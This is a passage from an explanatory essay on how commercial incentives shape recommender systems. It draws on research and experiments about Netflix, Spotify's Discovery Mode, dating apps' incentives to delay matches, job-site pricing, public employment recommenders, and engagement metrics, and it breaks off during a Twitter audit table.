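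Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's taste. To do so, the researchers used the small random variations that the recommender introduces in order to learn. They then checked their model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of some kinds of title and less of others, for example more films and fewer series. The model predicted fairly well what viewers of the demoted titles would do instead, including how many would watch nothing, with a correlation of 0.86 between prediction and result.

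The model let researchers estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches something on a given day.

| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation, the leading method of about 2015, which infers hidden traits of users and titles from past viewing | −4% |

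These figures are probably too low, because the model assumes people would keep trusting recommendations that had got worse. Even so, 84% of engagement would remain if the home page were filled at random, since people can still search for a title or continue a series they have started.

The researchers decline to draw precise conclusions about consumer welfare. A recommendation can tell people about a film they will love or just display a title prominently, and viewing records look the same in both cases. Recommended titles get far more viewing than the same titles would get from average users to whom Netflix did not recommend them. Only about 7% of that gap comes from the effect that a recommendation would have on any user. The rest comes from picking people who were already more likely to watch the title, or who respond more strongly to the suggestion. This counts against the view that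 recommendations work mainly through prominent placement. Netflix is mostly finding the right audience for each title, but people in that audience may still regret watching it.

An experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers gives some direct evidence of recommendation quality. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared members whose recommender Netflix had frozen with members who received every improvement released over 60 days. The improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%, and moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. They also led members to give 0.57% more positive ratings, but the share of plays that members rated positively fell slightly.

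Aridor and colleagues conclude that members found more titles they liked, while the average title was about as good as before. The extra plays may have been marginal ones, since people tend to like titles less as they play more of them. The extra viewing is a modest benefit if it replaced a dull evening and possibly a loss if it replaced sleep, but ratings and viewing time cannot show what it replaced.

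### Subscribers who forget to cancel

Subscriptions usually renew without the subscriber deciding anything, since the company charges the card again unless the subscriber cancels. But when a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the subscriber typically has to enter the new details to keep the service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these replacements to see what people do when they have to decide. In records from a large American card network, cancellations rose sharply in the month of replacement at all ten subscription services they studied.

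They fitted two models to this pattern. In the first, people forget about their subscriptions, and in an ordinary month only 18% of subscribers on average think about whether to continue, with a range from 4% to 50% across services. At 18%, someone who no longer wants a service takes five or six months on average to cancel it. This forgetfulness raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average. In the second model, people pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, and the increase is 120%. If companies had to ask for an active decision every six months, they would lose a little under half of this extra revenue.

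Einav and colleagues are not allowed to name the ten services, which include entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, so the figures can't be applied to Netflix. The calculation also takes the initial subscribers as given. Some people foresee that they will forget to cancel, and Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. In *Discussion*, a commentary on their work, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. How bad that is depends on why they fail to cancel.

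Forgetfulness weakens the link between renewal and satisfaction. If only 18% of subscribers make a decision in a given month, most renewals don't show whether the service was any good. Forgetfulness also gives the company a reason to leave inactive subscribers alone, because a person who pays and never watches costs very little to serve, and an email recommending a new series might remind them to cancel. The best months for judging a recommender might be those when members have to re-enter their card details, because renewing then takes some effort and comes closer to endorsement.

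### Songs that cost Spotify less

A streaming company also has to pay for what it streams. If subscribers pay a flat fee, the company can increase its profit by steering them towards items that cost it less, as long as they do not mind enough to leave. Spotify's Discovery Mode programme is one example.

In Spotify's Discovery Mode, an artist's team or label selects songs for Spotify to promote. Spotify then becomes more likely to recommend them on its radio stations, in autoplay after a listener's choice ends, and in several kinds of personalised mix. The team or label pays nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps a commission from the royalties on those streams. A Spotify statement quoted in MusicTech's *Artists criticise Spotify’s Discovery feed for deducting 30% of royalties* put the commission at 30%. Streams of the same song elsewhere earn the full rate.

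If a label earns 30% less per stream in those places, it needs about 43% more streams there to earn as much as before. It needs fewer if new listeners go on to play the song elsewhere. But if every label joins, no song gains an advantage and every label earns 30% less on those streams. The House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned Spotify of such a "race to the bottom". Spotify (2021) replied that the programme helps unknown artists who can't afford other marketing, and that participants in the trial had gained over 40% more listeners on average.

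The effect on listeners gets less attention. If a listener would finish one song 80% of the time and another, enrolled in Discovery Mode, 78% of the time, a small boost is enough to put the enrolled song first. The listener loses almost nothing and will never notice, and Spotify keeps part of the royalty.

Spotify told Congress that it puts listener satisfaction first, recommends enrolled songs only to people it expects to like them, and promotes a song less if many listeners skip it. These safeguards limit how bad a promoted song can be, but they don't ensure that it is the one the listener would have liked most. Similarly, in Lee's model of sponsored products, Amazon only has to make its advice good enough to follow. Spotify also said that algorithmic discovery accounted for a small percentage of its streams, so the total effect may be small.

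Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify user, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that its supposedly personal recommendations kept featuring major-label stars who didn't fit her listening habits. Spotify called the allegations "nonsense" and said it clearly discloses the programme, according to Legal Newsline's *Payola class action against Spotify heads to arbitration*. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use. Those terms also rule out a class action, according to Legal Reader's *Spotify Lawsuit Moved Into Arbitration*. The judge did not decide whether the complaint was true. Spotify could settle the question by giving some listeners recommendations without the boost and publishing how many songs each group skips and saves.

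### Plans with advertisements

Netflix has sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since 2022, and on that plan it earns more when a member watches longer. Suppose the plan costs $8 a month and each hour contains eight advertisements, for which advertisers pay three cents apiece. A member who watches 30 hours a month brings in $7.20 from advertisers, nearly as much as the fee, and each further hour adds 24 cents. The company still has reason to avoid driving the member away, since it would lose both the fee and the advertising revenue.

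A company that sells two plans recovers part of what it loses by annoying people on the cheaper one, because some of them upgrade, as irritated Pandora listeners did.

There is no public evidence that Netflix ranks titles differently to sell more advertising. Li and colleagues write that the new ranker can take into account facts such as a member's plan, country and length of membership, but none of the rewards they describe depends on advertising revenue. The ranker could still learn that people on different plans watch differently, and Netflix could add a reward for advertising revenue without subscribers being able to tell.

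### What would show that paying leaves users better off

Comparing Netflix subscribers with TikTok users would prove little about whether subscriptions make recommenders serve their users. People who pay for entertainment differ from those who don't, films differ from strangers' videos, and $15 a month is itself a cost to the user. Higher retention is also weak evidence that a recommender serves its users, because many people forget to cancel.

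A convincing experiment would keep the catalogue and the users the same and change only what the recommender optimises. A company with free and paid versions could give a random group of its free users the recommender it had tuned for subscribers. After some months, it would ask this group and the other free users what they were glad to have seen and what they regretted, and check outcomes such as sleep. To judge the subscription as a whole, it would also have to randomise who pays and subtract the fee from any benefit.

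No company appears to have published such an experiment. The Facebook and Pandora experiments varied only the advertisements. Netflix's experiments compare one recommender for subscribers with another, and mostly measure viewing. So the case for subscriptions rests on incentives. These are better than a free feed's in one respect, because on a plan without advertisements the company earns nothing from an hour that the subscriber regrets. The case also requires that satisfied customers have a reason to stay, but someone who meets the right person on a dating app has no reason to keep subscribing.

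## What do dating and job sites optimise, when success sends the user away?

A dating app can lose two customers when it brings a couple together, and someone who finds a good job stops visiting job sites. Dating and job sites also have a harder prediction to make than Netflix does, because the person or employer they recommend can reject the user.

### Predicting two choices at once

On a typical dating app, each user sees a list of other people and likes some of them, and two people match once each has liked the other. A reciprocal recommender therefore predicts both choices and multiplies the probabilities:

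chance of a match = chance that A likes B × chance that B likes A

*Beyond Personalization* (2019), a review of research on recommenders that serve several parties, credits a system called RECON with being the first to use reciprocity in online dating.

| | Chance that Sam likes them | Chance that they like Sam | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Alex | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.09** |
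| Kim | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

By Sam's taste alone, Robin comes first. By the chance of a match, Alex comes first and Robin last.

But Alex suits a lot of other people too. If the app shows Alex to 50 users who each have the same 9% chance of a match as Sam, Alex can expect 4.5 matches, and may have time for only one date. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) therefore multiplies the chance of a match by (1 − e^−μ)/μ, where μ is roughly the number of matches a person can expect. This factor is the chance that a particular match is chosen when the person picks one at random. For Alex it is 0.22, which cuts Sam's chance of a date from 9% to 2%. If the app shows Kim to only five people, with a 6% chance each, the factor is 0.86 and Sam's chance of a date with Kim is about 5%, so Kim becomes the best recommendation.

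Job sites have the same difficulty. *A Best-of-Both Approach to Improve Match Predictions and Reciprocal Recommendations* (2024) describes a ranking method based on the assumption that job seekers become less likely to answer each company as more companies write to them. Tomita and Hashizume (2023) argue in *Fast and Examination-agnostic Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* that showing popular users too often reduces the total number of matches and is unfair to everyone else.

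Researchers therefore often try to maximise the total number of matches. *MODE* (2026) uses the expected number of matches between candidates and employers as its measure of social welfare. This may make one user's list slightly worse to improve other people's. The total is still a proxy, because on a dating app it counts two people who never exchange a message the same as two people who marry.

### What a good match costs a dating app

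A company that can predict matches may not want to make them quickly. Suppose two dating apps each charge $20 a month and each lose 10% of their subscribers a month for reasons unrelated to the app, such as meeting someone at work.

| | Slower app | Faster app |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers who find a partner each month | 5% | 10% |
| Subscribers who leave for other reasons | 10% | 10% |
| Average stay | 6.7 months | 5 months |
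| Revenue per subscriber | $133 | $100 |

The faster app works twice as well but earns a quarter less from each customer, so it would have to attract a third more new customers to earn as much.

An app that finds someone a lasting relationship in three weeks earns three weeks of revenue, while one that keeps offering people who are nearly right can earn years of it. Griffith concludes from this that the whole industry has chosen to serve its users slightly badly, for economic reasons rather than out of malice. But users who get nowhere also leave, so it isn't obvious how badly an app can serve them before it loses money.

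### Gieselmann's model of deliberate mismatching

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models how a monopoly dating site would behave if it maximised only profit and knew exactly how desirable each user was.

Each user in the model has a type, a number that measures desirability, and everyone agrees on the ranking. A match is worth the product of the two types to each partner, so two people of type 2 get 4 each, a mixed couple gets 2 each, and two people of type 1 get 1 each. The total value is highest when the app pairs people of the same type.

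In every period, some users drop out for outside reasons. Each remaining user pays a fee or puts up with advertisements, and sees one recommended person. Each of the two accepts if the match is worth more to them than what they can expect from searching further, after subtracting the additional fees or nuisance from advertisements. If both accept, they leave together. Otherwise, they try again in the next period.

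Gieselmann studies the steady state, in which as many people of each type join as leave. If the app matches people more slowly, more people are using it at any moment. Profit is the number of active users multiplied by what each one brings in per period, so the app can gain from matching people slowly, as long as they still find it worthwhile to join and keep searching.

In an example with two types of user, 50 sought-after people and 200 less sought-after people join each side of the app every month. For simplicity, nobody leaves for reasons unrelated to the app. Each person in a match gains $120 if both are sought-after, $60 if only one is, and $30 if neither is. Everyone pays the same monthly fee.

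If the app pairs equally sought-after users with each other in the first month, it can charge at most $30, because the less sought-after users would refuse to pay more. It then earns 250 × $30 = $7,500 a month from each side.

Suppose instead that the app cuts its fee to $20 and shows sought-after users a less sought-after person two times out of three. They turn these people down and wait three months on average for someone of their own type. Waiting costs them $60 in fees and leaves them $60 of the $120, which makes it just as good as settling. One time in three, the less sought-after users meet someone who rejects them, so they stay for a month and a half on average and pay $30, which is all that their match is worth. Each side now has 150 sought-after and 300 less sought-after users at any time. The app earns 450 × $20 = $9,000, which is 20% more than before, even though its fee is a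 third lower and its recommendations are worse.

| What the app does | Monthly fee | Average stay | Monthly revenue from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs like with like, one fee | $30 | 1 month | $7,500 |
| Often mismatches people, one fee | $20 | 3 months for the sought-after, 1.5 for the rest | $9,000 |
| Pairs like with like, a separate fee for each type | $120 for the sought-after, $30 for the rest | 1 month | **$12,000** |

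Mismatching is unprofitable when the app can charge each type the full value of a good match, as in the last row. The app then earns most by making that match at once, because a delay only postpones the payment and risks losing the customer. Users get no net benefit, because the fee equals the match's full value. The sought-after users are better off with the slow app, which leaves them $60 each.

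In this example everyone ends up with the right kind of partner, but later. Gieselmann finds that when a larger share of users are sought after, the app can earn more by getting some of them to settle for less sought-after partners, which creates lasting mismatches as well as delay.

Real apps' pricing is closer to the single fee than to a separate price for each person. Few people would pay a large sum online before meeting anyone, and Gieselmann notes that Apple's App Store caps in-app purchases at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that. Advertising also gives apps a reason to prolong the search. Doubling the number of ads in a month less than doubles the revenue, because people start ignoring them, so an app earns more by showing a few ads over a long search than many in a short one.

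Some users overestimate how desirable they are. In the model, they reject everyone who would accept them and are rejected by everyone they want, so they keep paying until they give up or meet someone elsewhere. If enough users do this, prolonging the search is profitable even when the app can charge each type separately. With the example's mix of types and a 10% monthly chance of leaving for outside reasons, Gieselmann's formula gives a threshold of about 3% of the less sought-after users.

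Gieselmann's model assumes that people agree about who is attractive and that the app knows exactly how desirable each user is, neither of which is true in practice. It also holds the number of new arrivals constant, so a monopoly that makes very good matches gains no extra customers from its reputation. This assumption probably matters most, because reputation is the main reason to expect a monopoly to behave better.

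### What could make good matching pay

Couples tell their friends how they met, which is free advertising for the app. In the earlier example, the faster app needs a third more newcomers to catch up. A small, little-known app may attract that many, but it is much harder for one that most single people have already tried. Users also can't see whom the app didn't show them, so they have trouble telling a poor recommender from bad luck.

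New people become single every month, so a successful dating app can lose the couples it creates without running out of customers. But if newcomers would join regardless of how well the app matches people, they give the company no reason to improve.

Competition helps if dissatisfied people switch. *Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) studies when rival matchmakers would offer effective matching and when they would hold back. INSEAD Knowledge explains that this depends partly on how patient customers are. People in no hurry will stay with a cheap, less effective service until they want to settle down, so having many patient users weakens the incentive to improve. The dating market is also concentrated. Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and Match, and Gieselmann cites evidence that users regard even Tinder and its rival Bumble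 as almost independent products rather than substitutes.

A dating site can serve some users better by showing them fewer candidates. eHarmony let members see at most seven new candidates and charged over 25% more than Match, which let members browse thousands. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2017) explains how eHarmony could charge more. A longer list gives a user more choice, but it also gives the people on that list more choice, which makes each of them more likely to prefer someone else. People who strongly dislike being alone care more about avoiding rejection than about having the widest choice, so they will pay for a site that restricts both sides. In the paper's model, this is true even if the site picks the candidates at random. On this explanation, eHarmony's members were paying to shorten their search, though an outsider who saw only the short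 list and the high price might suspect a scheme to prolong it.

Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024), in *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, study which improvements would be profitable for a dating app. People in their model differ in taste but not in overall desirability. Two people meet, leave the app, and gradually learn how well they suit each other. If they split up, either can pay to return. Suppose joining is free, returning costs $40, and 60% of couples split up and come back. Each newcomer then returns 1.5 times on average and pays $60. If better information about compatibility cuts the share to 50%, the average newcomer returns once and pays $40.

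Antler and colleagues conclude that the app profits from introducing people faster and loses from predicting compatibility better, although users benefit from both. Faster introductions don't make couples any better suited, but they make it more attractive to leave a mediocre partner and try again. The result suggests that an app can make noticeable improvements, such as more people to meet and less waiting, and still neglect predicting compatibility, which matters most to its users.

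A success fee would bring the company's interests closer to its users'. If an app charged a couple $300 when they left together and nothing before then, a slow match would only delay its income. But couples could deny that they had met through the app, and the company would still have no reason to care whether they stayed together. Collecting the fee only after a year together would give it one, but that would be even harder to enforce.

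### What is known about real dating apps

None of these models shows what any real company does. Tinder describes its algorithm publicly in general terms, and Hinge says it uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, according to Gieselmann. In that algorithm, published in 1962, each person on one side proposes to their favourite on the other. Those who receive proposals hold on to the best one so far and reject the rest, and the rejected propose to their next choice, until nobody has a proposal left to make. In the final matching, no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they got. But the quality of the match depends on how accurate the preferences are, and outsiders cannot tell from Hinge's statement how well the company estimates them or what else affects the order of profiles.

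Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". On Valentine's Day 2024, six plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in California alleging that its owner, Match Group, uses hidden algorithms and game-like features to lock people into paying without finding love (Michigan Public, 2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes the complaint's central claim, that Match's business depends on "the monopolization of users' attention". Match Group called the claims "preposterous" and said countless people had begun relationships on its apps and then deleted the apps, according to Top Class Actions.

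That defence does not refute the theory, because in the two-type example every user eventually finds a suitable partner and the app still profits by making them wait. In the lawsuit, the court never ruled on whether the apps hold back good matches, because a federal judge sent the claims to arbitration under the apps' terms of service. MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025) reports that the court case ended in December 2025.

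Match Group settled a separate case with the US Federal Trade Commission in August 2025 for $14 million. The agency had alleged that the company tricked people into subscribing, locked them out of their accounts and made cancelling needlessly hard, according to *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M* (2025). The allegations fit a company that wants to keep people paying, but they concern billing and are not evidence about whom the apps recommend.

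Dating apps have an incentive to delay good matches, but it remains unproven that they do so deliberately. Data on couples don't settle the question. Gieselmann cites a study from before the large apps which found that online dating produced roughly efficient matches, and a 2024 study which found that people who had met online were less satisfied with their marriages. Neither result isolates the effect of the recommender, since people who meet online may differ from other couples in many ways. Stronger evidence would be an internal test in which a ranking produced more couples but lost subscription revenue, and the company rejected it for that reason. No such test or outside audit of the question appears to be public.

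### A job site where employers paid

A job site also loses a user who finds a job, but on most job sites the employer pays. Griffith built the recommender for one such site about twelve years ago.

The site treated two job seekers as similar if they had viewed many of the same jobs, and recommended to each what the other had viewed. Its similarity score approximated the number of jobs both had viewed divided by the number either had viewed. If two people had each viewed ten jobs, five of them in common, the score would be 5 ÷ 15, or one third. According to Griffith, the system worked very well, though it had no information about anyone's skills.

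Griffith's explanation is that employers, job seekers and the site all wanted good matches. Employers wanted suitable people who would stay, job seekers wanted jobs they would do well in, and the site wanted employers to keep posting. A person who kept returning month after month was a sign of failure, so nobody had a reason to maximise visits.

But the same essay mentions that the recommendation page earned nothing, while the site's search page made money. The new page became so popular that it drew people away from search, which for a while cost the company thousands of dollars a day. Griffith presents this as a sign of how well the recommender worked, but it also shows that the company's incentives were not fully aligned. Good matches may have served its long-run interest, but its daily revenue came from search traffic, which a better service for job seekers reduced.

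The account is one engineer's recollection. Its measure of success is traffic, and it gives no figures on how many people got jobs or kept them. It supports a narrower conclusion than Griffith's, which is that charging employers removes a site's reason to keep people searching forever, but what the site optimises still depends on exactly what employers pay for.

### Paying for clicks, applications or hires

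Suppose a job site can show an unemployed accountant one of three jobs. The first is at a famous games company where many people would like to work. The second is an ordinary accounting post nearby. The third is a night shift in a warehouse that is always hiring. The site charges employers $1 for a click, $10 for an application or $1,000 for a hire.

| | Games company | Accounting post | Warehouse |
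|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of an application | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Chance of a hire | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.4% |
| Expected revenue, paid per click | **$0.20** | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Expected revenue, paid per application | $0.20 | **$0.30** | $0.20 |
| Expected revenue, paid per hire | $0.20 | $1.50 | **$4.00** |

Each way of charging leads the site to rank a different job first. Payment per click rewards an attractive headline, even if most readers lose interest after clicking. Payment per application rewards jobs that people seriously want, but the site earns as much from a hopeless application as from a promising one. Payment per hire in this case favours a job that the accountant is likely to leave soon, because the warehouse would then pay the site again for a replacement, although this way of charging sounds closest to what the job seeker needs. A refund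 for workers who quit within six months would reduce this problem. Payment per hire also gives employers a reason to conceal hires, which are much harder for a site to observe than clicks.

Employers may also pay different amounts for the same event. If the games company offers $3 per click and the others $1, its lead grows for a reason unrelated to the job seeker. A flat fee per posting avoids this, because the site earns nothing from any single click or application and mainly needs each employer to get enough good candidates that it posts again.

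The recommenders that commercial job sites have published mostly predict early steps towards a hire. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) lists the targets as clicks and applications for Indeed, applications and saved jobs for LinkedIn, and applications for CareerBuilder. Economists who test recommenders with public employment services more often aim for hires.

Bied and colleagues argue that the right target for job seekers is the expected gain from applying, rather than any of these. This is the chance of being hired multiplied by how much better the job is than continued search, minus the cost of applying and the disappointment of a probable rejection. Suppose each application costs the accountant the equivalent of $50 in time and disappointment. The games job would be worth $10,000 more than continued search, but the chance of success is 1%, so applying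 gains $100 − $50 = $50. The accounting post is worth $6,000 more and offers a 5% chance, for a gain of $250. The warehouse job is worth $500 more and offers a 20% chance, for a gain of $50. The accounting post offers the largest gain, although it's neither the most desirable job nor the easiest to get.

Two randomised experiments with the French public employment service tested the idea. In the first, job seekers responded better to lists that combined their stated wishes with their hiring prospects than to lists based on either alone. The second added an algorithm that predicted applications and another that approximated the expected gain. Both did much better than the older systems, especially in clicks and applications. By the researchers' own measure of welfare, the algorithm based on expected gain came close to the best possible, and the one that predicted applications was only slightly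 behind.

That is encouraging for sites that charge per application. Applying takes effort, so people tend to do it when they want the job and think they have a chance, which makes an application much more informative than a click. However, the welfare figures come from a model of how people search, not from asking them later whether they were glad they applied. The model also ignores competition between job seekers who see the same recommendation.

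### What happens when public services recommend jobs

Public employment services don't need clicks or subscriptions, so their experiments show what job recommenders can achieve without a commercial motive. These services can also link what people do online to official employment records.

The largest experiment took place in Sweden. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built a recommender for the country's biggest job board, which is free for job seekers and employers. Like Griffith's, it relied on people who had clicked on the same jobs. The experiment covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. A random half of the users saw recommendations, and a random half of the vacancies could appear in them. The researchers also kept some local markets out of the experiment, to see whether users who saw recommendations were taking jobs from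 others.

Users who saw recommendations clicked 44% more on the recommended jobs and slightly less on others. Among the roughly 245,000 people whose work records the researchers could use, those who saw recommendations had about 0.7% higher employment, in relative terms, over the next six months. *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, a later abstract of the study, gives 0.6%. People had been in work for about 40% of the months before the experiment, so a 0.7% rise means roughly one more person in work for every 400 who saw recommendations. The effect is small, but showing a list on a website costs very little. The effect was about twice as large for young, unemployed and less educated people.

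The recommendations increased applications to the suggested jobs by 9%, but the extra applications succeeded less often than those people would have sent anyway. Crowding reduced the gain only slightly, perhaps partly because the researchers removed the most popular vacancies, about 15% of the total, from the recommendations. The system helped most when it suggested jobs that few others had clicked on.

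The French employment service runs La Bonne Boîte, a site that directs people to firms likely to hire, including firms that have not advertised a job. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) randomised about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. About 500,000 people received emails with links to particular firms. The researchers chose these links to maximise total expected employment, which meant limiting how many people they sent to any one firm.

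The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. Only about 7% of people applied to a firm that the email recommended, one percentage point more than would have done so anyway. The advice was good, since an application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to an average firm on the site. Firms that received more applications seemed to accept a smaller share of them, but the estimates are imprecise because so few people applied.

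The clearest evidence of crowding comes from Denmark. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with all of the country's roughly 92,000 unemployment benefit recipients. Some saw suggestions for other occupations that might suit them, some saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had chosen, and some saw both. They also varied, by region, the share of job seekers who received advice.

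Where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, the recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5 to 9.5% over the following year. Where more than three quarters received it, the recipients did no better than job seekers without advice, because they had applied for the same kinds of job and were competing with each other. Job seekers who received no advice did not lose out, and may have gained slightly.

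The Danish system suggested occupations and gave similar suggestions to people with similar profiles. The Swedish system suggested particular vacancies and left out the most popular ones. These differences could explain why crowding was serious in Denmark and minor in Sweden, though no experiment has compared the two designs directly.

Two smaller sets of results agree with the Swedish and French ones. In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, a Swiss trial with just over 1,250 participants, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) found that both kinds of recommendation tended to help people find work. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* tested recommendations to employers on a site for online work. Employers who received suggestions of whom to recruit for technical jobs filled 20% more of those vacancies, with no sign that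 the suggested workers displaced others.

Given the Danish result, any company that tests a job recommender on a small share of its users could find a large benefit that disappears once everyone gets the same advice. If the company charges per click or per application, it may not see the problem in its revenue, because people who compete for the same jobs still click and apply.

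## How well do engagement metrics measure what is good for users?

Companies that run social feeds, streaming services and job sites can miss harm to their users if they measure only engagement. If someone watches 14 videos in a sitting instead of 10, the company sees the extra four but not whether watching them did the person any good. It may have left the person worse off, even if the company meant well and sold no advertising.

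### Users who can't stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more, or may be hoping that the host will take it away. A host who goes by how much is left will refill the bowl in both cases. Refilling would be fine if the bowl held salad. Similarly, the platform in their model aims to make its users as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay.

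Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how sessions tend to go.

Four numbers describe a feed and its user:

- v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
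- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item makes the user go on to the next one by impulse, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The user stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that they have had enough, but impulse carries them through another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs them W. Therefore:

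net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5, the time would be worth 1 elsewhere, and the feed starts with no moreishness at all.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | **7** |
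| Videos that end on cliffhangers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Stronger cliffhangers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Better videos and cliffhangers both lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, so an A/B test that measured session length would score them equally. But the better videos raise the benefit to the user from 5 to 7, while the cliffhangers cut it to 1.

If the company keeps strengthening the cliffhangers, sessions grow to 15 items, at which point the user gains nothing from the app. If it makes them slightly stronger still, the user quits "cold turkey", which baffles the company because engagement had been rising steadily and this was one of its most engaged users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its feed, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. Shoppers in Lee's model of sponsored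 products could also end up with nothing, but that was because Amazon was pursuing revenue, whereas this platform misreads its data.

Moreishness can also come with real enjoyment. Suppose the editing that makes a video harder to leave also makes it more fun, so that an item's value is 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the session grows from 10 items to 11 and the net benefit grows from 5 to 6. Beyond that point the session keeps getting longer but the benefit shrinks, reaching zero at nearly 19 items. Longer sessions therefore indicate greater benefit only up to 11 items, and the session data don't show where this changes.

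In this model, retention measures user benefit better than session length does, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But retention changes only when users leave for good, and the user of the cliffhanger feed keeps returning while the benefit falls from 5 to almost nothing. Real users are probably worse than the model's at predicting how long they will be stuck in an app. If they underestimate it, they will keep opening an app that makes them worse off, and retention won't alert the company to the harm.

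The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, so an hour spent on impulse counts as a loss even if the person later remembers it fondly.

### Tastes the recommender never learns

Engagement can mislead even when users have no trouble with self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option they like best from those shown to them but still do badly.

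On each visit, the service shows the user two items. The user picks one or does something else, and a pick counts as engagement. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone. Niche items appeal little to most people, but a small minority loves them. The service can identify this minority only by showing people niche items.

For example, a music app might have 1,000 users, one of whom would love Hungarian fiddle tunes. Under the model, a user who sees two hits plays one of them on 84% of visits. If the app replaces one hit with a fiddle tune, the fan plays it almost every time, but the others play something on only 76% of visits. Trying this once on everyone therefore loses about 89 plays. The app must then repeat the trial on the 90 or so people who picked the fiddle tune by chance, which loses a few more. Once it has found the fan, it gains 0.16 plays per visit, or about 16 over the next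 hundred visits. An app that maximises plays over that period should therefore not try to find the fan.

Besbes and colleagues prove the general result that, if the minority is small enough, a recommender maximises engagement by showing popular items forever. This is because a play counts as one play however much the listener loves the song. The fan was already playing hits on 84% of visits, so making that person very happy can add plays on at most the remaining 16%.

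They also test a recommender that starts with one popular and one niche item, and drops the niche item if the user's choices suggest no special taste for it. With a planning horizon of roughly a hundred visits, this design lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%.

The 53% depends heavily on the assumption that the fewer people like a niche item, the more intensely each of them values it. The lone fiddle fan values a tune at 999, when a hit is worth 1. All of the lasting gain goes to this tiny minority. The small loss of engagement is the more useful result, since it suggests that a service can try unusual items as long as it shows popular ones next to them. Many services, including Netflix, already do some of this.

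What becomes popular also depends partly on luck. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality, measured in a control group, poorly predicted its success. So a recommender that shows everyone the popular items may not even show the majority its favourites.

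### The Twitter audit

Lerman also argues that recommenders learn people's quick reactions best. Anger and envy produce clicks faster and more often than reflection does, and they are easier to predict because they work in much the same way from person to person. The argument is theoretical and offers no new data, but it implies a testable prediction that a feed ranked by engagement will contain more emotional material than people would choose if they thought about it.

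Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in mixed order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions they thought the author was expressing, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

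The table shows the difference between the engagement-based and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied from one another.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

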